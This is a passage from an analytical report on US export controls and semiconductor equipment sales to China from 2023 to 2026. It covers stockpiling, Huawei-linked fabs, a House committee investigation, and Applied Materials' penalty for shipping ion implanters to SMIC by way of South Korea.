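Sales of memory equipment also showed signs of stockpiling. Applied's sales of DRAM equipment jumped from $795 million to $1.32 billion in the autumn of 2023, more than in any quarter since at least the end of 2017. According to an investor's notes, *Applied Materials Q4 and FY-23 Results*, managers attributed this largely to Chinese customers. The investor suspected that these customers had brought purchases forward, but one unusual quarter could equally reflect the timing of a single new fab.

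Wennink's other explanation was that China needed the machines. He said that more than half of the world's investment in renewable energy was in China, and that China spent more on imported chips than on imported oil, so he did not expect demand for mature-node equipment to level off. This explanation fits the 2024 figures better than his remark about the backlog. But a fab that expected both growth and new restrictions would buy early for both reasons, and we couldn't tell from its orders which mattered more.

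The value of China's chipmaking machinery imports reached record highs, according to Apricitas Economics' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating*, so weak demand elsewhere cannot fully explain China's larger share of toolmakers' sales. Imports from the United States only recovered to their level before the controls, while those from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore surged. Some of the machines from Singapore were probably American, since KLA and Applied both have factories there. Allen calculates that the three big US toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times American exports of such equipment in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024.

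By Voronoi's figures, ASML's China sales grew from about €0.4 billion in 2014 to €2.9 billion in 2022, or roughly 28% a year. At that rate, they would have reached about €4.8 billion in 2024, but they reached €10.2 billion. Some combination of old orders, stockpiling and faster expansion must account for the other €5.4 billion. ASML's statements suggest that old orders best explain the 2023 sales, while the talk of digestion in mid-2024 suggests that stockpiling was a large part of what followed.

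### Did the controls backfire?

Allen's main objection to claims like Maire's is that China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. A government plan of 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. The 2015 roadmap for the industrial programme Made in China 2025 set targets for Chinese companies to supply half of the tools for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020, and to make immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. According to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023), the think tank Bruegel estimated that Chinese chipmakers were by far the world's most heavily subsidised between 2014 and 2018.

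The toolmakers' accounts also show that their growth in China began too early for the 2022 controls to have caused it. Applied, Lam and KLA's combined revenue from China grew faster than their revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). This is compatible with Maire's argument, which was that fear added to China's purchases, not that it started the growth. Allen attributes the later growth to Chinese fabs buying ahead of future controls, so he agrees with much of Maire's account of their motives.

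Allen and Maire disagree about whether fabs were only buying early. If they were, as Allen describes, they would later buy less and end up with much the same capacity. Maire describes fabs buying machines they would never otherwise have bought. Lam's China sales in 2025 were well above their 2023 peak, which is evidence against a simple case of early buying, although other purchases did fall after 2024.

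Allen concedes that fear of controls changed how Chinese companies behaved. After the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018, China's leaders pushed harder for self-reliance. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began to remove American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, but it was preparing for what Washington might do, as Maire later said the whole industry was.

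Maire had also warned that toolmakers would eventually suffer as China learned to make its own equipment. Allen calculated that Chinese companies still supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated about 15%. Their research spending had grown very quickly before the controls, and the growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests that stockpiling may have contributed to a slowdown, because a fab that stockpiles foreign machines needs fewer Chinese ones. If so, the panic buying that Maire described protected Lam and Applied from their Chinese rivals for a time.

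Allen's study supports Maire most strongly on mature nodes. Allen thinks China would probably have expanded its chipmaking enormously whatever Washington did, but that the controls shifted its purchases from advanced tools to older ones. He adds that companies elsewhere have become wary of investing in mature nodes because they fear Chinese overcapacity, so Maire's worry about GlobalFoundries is reasonable. But this doesn't show that the controls failed at their stated aim, which was to preserve a lead in advanced chips. They had left most mature-node production unrestricted.

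## October 2024 to December 2026: end-use gaps, enforcement and falling purchases

Toolmakers report their sales to China as a single figure, so their accounts don't show which Chinese companies bought the machines or what they made with them. SemiAnalysis published some of this information in October 2024, and a US congressional committee published more a year later. In 2026, Applied Materials admitted to shipments that broke export rules. By then, the purchases Maire had described were slowing.

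### The fab next door

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019. In the SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) described a network of chip plants that Huawei controlled through other companies, many of them not on the list. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. This was 27% more than in 2023, and the network had spent almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. The estimate is partly a forecast, because two months of the year remained, and it depends on SemiAnalysis's judgement of which companies belong to Huawei.

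An unlisted company could import almost any Western machine, apart from EUV scanners and a few others, by saying it would make mature chips. One such company, Pengjin, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. At SMIC, a bridge with an automated overhead track joined two fabs, only one of which was listed. Wafers could cross to the unlisted building, go through machines imported for mature chips and come back. A buyer could also have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab.

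The purchases themselves relied on gaps in the export controls, but if SMIC sent 7-nanometre wafers over the bridge, that was diversion. Patel and colleagues clearly believe it did, though their satellite photographs and ownership chart show only that it would have been easy. They call the violations "egregious", but most of the tool sales they describe were lawful.

They also described two gaps unrelated to neighbouring buildings. Lam could not export a certain etch chamber, needed for the newest transistors, from its American factories, but it could sell the same chamber from its Malaysian factory, even to a customer on the Entity List, as long as no US persons took part. The second gap benefited the memory maker CXMT. Its DRAM process fell under the October 2022 controls, but the 2023 update changed how the half-pitch was calculated, which put the same process just outside them.

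The evidence about Huawei's plants comes from SemiAnalysis, and Maire's posts that autumn were mostly about demand. In October he wrote that the risk from Chinese spending had finally caught up with ASML, and in November Maire (2024), in *KLAC*, called the effect of sanctions a "great unknown". But Patel and colleagues connected his older claims about leaks and stockpiling, arguing that once Chinese companies realised they could get round the rules, they bought heavily because they expected Washington to close the gaps.

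In December, Maire (2024), in *If you believe in Hobbits you can believe in Rapidus*, said that a recent article by Patel and colleagues had confirmed his view of toolmakers' lobbying for sales to China. The article gave the example of two California legislators who, when toolmakers' revenue was close to a record, warned the Commerce Department that some companies risked a "death spiral". It also cited Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, who told investors that trade rules shut his company out of more than 10% of the Chinese market in 2023, and that it had still grown faster than the industry.

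### $38 billion, mostly legal

In December 2024 the United States added several more chipmakers to the Entity List, including SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which all had links to Huawei. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later found that all three had been among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five main toolmakers, as had SMIC and YMTC, which were already on the Entity List.

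The new rules also extended American law to many tools made in countries such as Malaysia and South Korea. This narrowed the gap that Lam's Malaysian factory had opened. But the rules exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments restricted certain tools but did not match the American limits on particular buyers.

The committee published its report in October 2025, after 11 months of work. The five toolmakers supplied sales data for the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, which the committee assumed was accurate. It showed each company summaries of the findings and incorporated some of their comments. The committee did not look for illegal sales or accuse anyone of making them, so its figures are mainly evidence of gaps in the controls.

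Maire was right that Chinese buying had increased greatly. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and their share of the companies' revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. Sales to China therefore grew by roughly $15 billion in two years, while sales to everyone else fell by about $9 billion.

Much less of the money came from companies already under restrictions. The committee counted a company as restricted if it, or a known parent, was on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment. Only the Entity List makes exporters apply for licences. In 2024 the toolmakers sold about $5 billion of equipment, or 13% of the total, to companies on one of the lists at the time. ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of this, Tokyo Electron for $1.23 billion and the three American companies together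 for $786 million. The American companies' share of these sales in dollars had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the combined amount for ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled.

Lam's mix of Chinese customers changed quickly. Companies already on a US list supplied 29% of its China revenue in its 2023 financial year and 7% in the next. The share from companies that Washington listed later, by February 2025, rose from about 10% to about 52%. The committee suggested that Lam might have redirected sales from the first group to the second. The figures don't prove this, since the newer companies were building fabs and would have needed machines anyway, but they show that Washington added companies to the Entity List well after they had started buying.

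Lithography followed a similar pattern, except that buyers switched to an older model. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion machines in 2023, Chinese orders for two of them, the 2050i and 2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, because most Chinese fabs could still buy it. China took 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022 and 70% in 2024. This closely matches Maire's statement in May 2023 that China was buying whatever the rules permitted.

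The committee also found that the Commerce Department had approved many sales to SMIC. Between 2021 and 2024, two toolmakers, which the committee did not name, applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. The department approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. These figures partly support Fuller's complaint about lenient licensing, but the committee did not know which machines the licences covered and thought it very likely that none were advanced.

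All five toolmakers cooperated with the investigation. The committee answered the warnings of ruin by quoting two of the companies' own executives. Peter Wennink, when he ran ASML, had said that if China were excluded from growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", and KLA's Rick Wallace had told investors much the same. The committee also accepted that the controls had had some effect, because China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only slightly since 2020.

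The committee's report mainly recommended a ban on selling machines that handle 300-millimetre wafers to any buyer in China. Maire had proposed the same limit in March 2023. Five days after the report came out, Maire (2025) remarked in the post *SEMICON West AZ* that Congress had woken up to China "long after cows are gone". The committee's figures support him on mature nodes, where Chinese fabs already had the machines, but less so on advanced chips, because those fabs still depended on the toolmakers for parts and servicing.

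### Ion implanters by way of South Korea

The best-documented violation is much smaller and older. When Reuters reported in November 2023 that prosecutors were investigating Applied, Maire correctly expected "hundreds of millions in potential fines". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, fined the company $252.5 million in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). The fine was exactly twice the value of the equipment involved, and Applied admitted the conduct.

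The case concerned ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied builds them in Gloucester, Massachusetts. On 25 September 2020 the Bureau told the company it now needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC. The next day, an Applied managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea.

Applied had been planning the Korean route since the spring. Workers in Gloucester partly built machines for SMIC, then shipped them to a subsidiary in South Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish them. The subsidiary completed and tested the machines and sent them to SMIC. Applied's Global Trade Group, made up of trade lawyers and compliance staff, reasoned that the Korean work "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean products, which American rules would not cover. The group drew up a checklist, and when a shipment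 passed it, staff overrode the automatic block on sales to SMIC.

But substantial transformation is a test from customs law, not from the export regulations, which cover American goods wherever they are. Foreign products are exempt if only a small share of their content is American, usually up to 25%, but a machine begun in Massachusetts and finished with parts from Massachusetts was never a foreign product. Between March 2021 and June 2022 Applied made 54 such shipments, worth $118 million, without the licences it needed. The Bureau also charged it with two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022.

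The Bureau accepted that Applied had misunderstood the law. But Applied's managers knew that the direct route required a licence, because they were applying for one at the same time. They also set up the Korean process only for SMIC and kept supplying every other customer from Gloucester.

Maire had suggested in 2023 that toolmakers had a motive to evade the rules because China was one of the few places still buying in a downturn. Applied's internal messages point instead to a fear of losing business to competitors. In January 2021 a manager warned that "SMIC has several of our competitors knocking on their door". Losing the implanter business would have cost $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing SMIC altogether more than $1 billion. Foreign rivals could supply most of what Applied sold there, so the gap between American and allied rules was already creating pressure to get round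 the American rules.

SMIC told Applied that the implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its fabs, so their price understates their importance to SMIC. The last completed shipment left four months before the October 2022 controls and more than a year before the surge in sales, so the case shows a toolmaker breaking the older Entity List restrictions, not the October 2022 controls. The shipments were also small compared with later sales, as Lam alone sold China about 14 times as much in a single quarter of 2023.

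Maire also expected Applied to live "under a microscope". It must now audit its China exports twice and send the results to the Bureau. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits, it could lose its export privileges for three years.

### Indigestion, licences or Chinese rivals

By the time of the settlement, Applied was selling less to China. Maire (2025), in *AMAT China Collapse and TSMC Timing Trimming*, wrote on 17 August that Chinese demand had finally fallen because of "indigestion & export issues". Applied had just told investors to expect about $500 million less from China in the next quarter, according to Futurum's *Applied Materials Q3 FY 2025 Results Show Solid Quarterly Performance*. Its managers said that Chinese customers were absorbing the capacity they had bought, and that the company was assuming none of its many pending licence applications would succeed that quarter. They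 did not say how much of the $500 million was due to each cause.

The decline had begun earlier and was uneven. China supplied 45% of Applied's revenue in the winter of 2023–24. TrendForce's *Applied Materials Faces $400M Revenue Loss* (2025) reported that the share was 31% a year later. It fell to 25% in the spring of 2025 and recovered to 35% in the summer. Applied then expected 29% for the autumn.

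| Toolmaker | Quarter | China share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | November 2024–January 2025 | 31% | TrendForce |
| Applied | February–April 2025 | 25% | TrendForce |
| ASML | January–March 2025 | 24% | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| KLA | April–June 2025 | 30% | TrendForce |
| Lam | April–June 2025 | 35% | Maire |

All of these were well below the peaks of 2023 and 2024, but "collapse" was too strong a word for the market as a whole. China's share could fall without its purchases falling, because by 2025 customers outside China were buying heavily again, especially for AI chips. The industry association SEMI forecast that spending on DRAM equipment would rise 39% in 2026. It also expected China to remain the largest equipment market until at least 2028. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found in March that China's imports of chipmaking equipment were still growing,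 though more slowly.

Stockpiling should lead to a pause in buying, and there were signs of one. SMIC warned in February 2025 that there might soon be too much mature-node capacity, DIGITIMES reported. KLA told shareholders that Chinese demand would fall that year, and Tokyo Electron cut its profit forecast partly because newer Chinese chipmakers were spending less than it had expected. But Lam's sales to China were still rising strongly that autumn, though it expected China to fall below 30% of its revenue in 2026.

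The effect of tighter rules is easier to measure. After the December 2024 controls, Applied stopped servicing machines for some Chinese customers and expected to lose $400 million of revenue in its 2025 financial year, about half of it in the February–April quarter. China's share of Applied's revenue fell from 31% to 25% that quarter, a drop of about $430 million on revenue of roughly $7.1 billion. The halted servicing would account for nearly half of that drop.

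In September 2025, the Commerce Department introduced the affiliate rule, which treated any company at least half-owned by a company on the Entity List as listed too. TrendForce reported that analysts expected the rule to drastically increase the number of companies that needed licences. Applied forecast that it would cost the company $600 million in sales in its 2026 financial year. Washington suspended the rule after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks that autumn, and Applied said those sales could go ahead, according to *Applied Materials Take Big Hit from Curbs to China Exports*. The customers evidently still wanted the machines. Even after the suspension, Applied expected Chinese spending on equipment to fall in 2026 and blamed tighter controls, according to TrendForce's *Applied Materials Flags a 2026 China Fab Spending Drop* (2025).

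Tighter American rules cannot easily explain why Applied did worse than Lam, which had to obey them too. Lam should have suffered more than Applied from the December 2024 listings, given how much it had been selling to the companies Washington listed. It must have found other Chinese buyers or obtained licences.

In February 2025 Maire had attributed Applied's weak forecast to lost market share as well as export rules. That September, analysts at the bank Mizuho said that the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura were gaining share in areas such as etching, and that Applied had $8 billion to $9 billion of China revenue exposed to them, according to the Barron's article *Applied Materials Faces Growing Risks in China, Analyst Says. The Stock Falls*. Applied denied losing share. Dickerson complained instead that foreign rivals were selling to Chinese companies that Applied could not serve, and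 the House committee's figures support that claim.

Chinese toolmakers were growing. The committee put their share of the Chinese market at 6% in 2020 and 14% in 2023. Naura rose from eighth place among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, and two other Chinese companies joined it in the top 20, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). But if better Chinese etch machines were the main cause of Applied's trouble, Lam, which leads in etch, should have had at least as much trouble. Applied may have been losing deposition sales to Naura, or business to Lam and Tokyo Electron. Maire's suggestion fits the difference between Applied and Lam better than his later talk of indigestion, though it isn't evidence that China could do without foreign tools.

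Washington tightened the rules again in the spring of 2026. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered some toolmakers to halt certain shipments to Hua Hong, whose group was preparing its own 7-nanometre process. AlphaStreet's *Applied Materials Faces a Fresh China Overhang* (2026) said that Applied, Lam and KLA were believed to be among the toolmakers that received the order. The order closed a gap at one group of fabs, much as the December 2024 listings had at others.

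Some members of Congress wanted to stop applying controls company by company. The MATCH Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced on 2 April, would write the existing American controls into law and press allies to adopt them, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it on 22 April, but it was still in Congress three months later, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had meanwhile warned Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some of its DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn.
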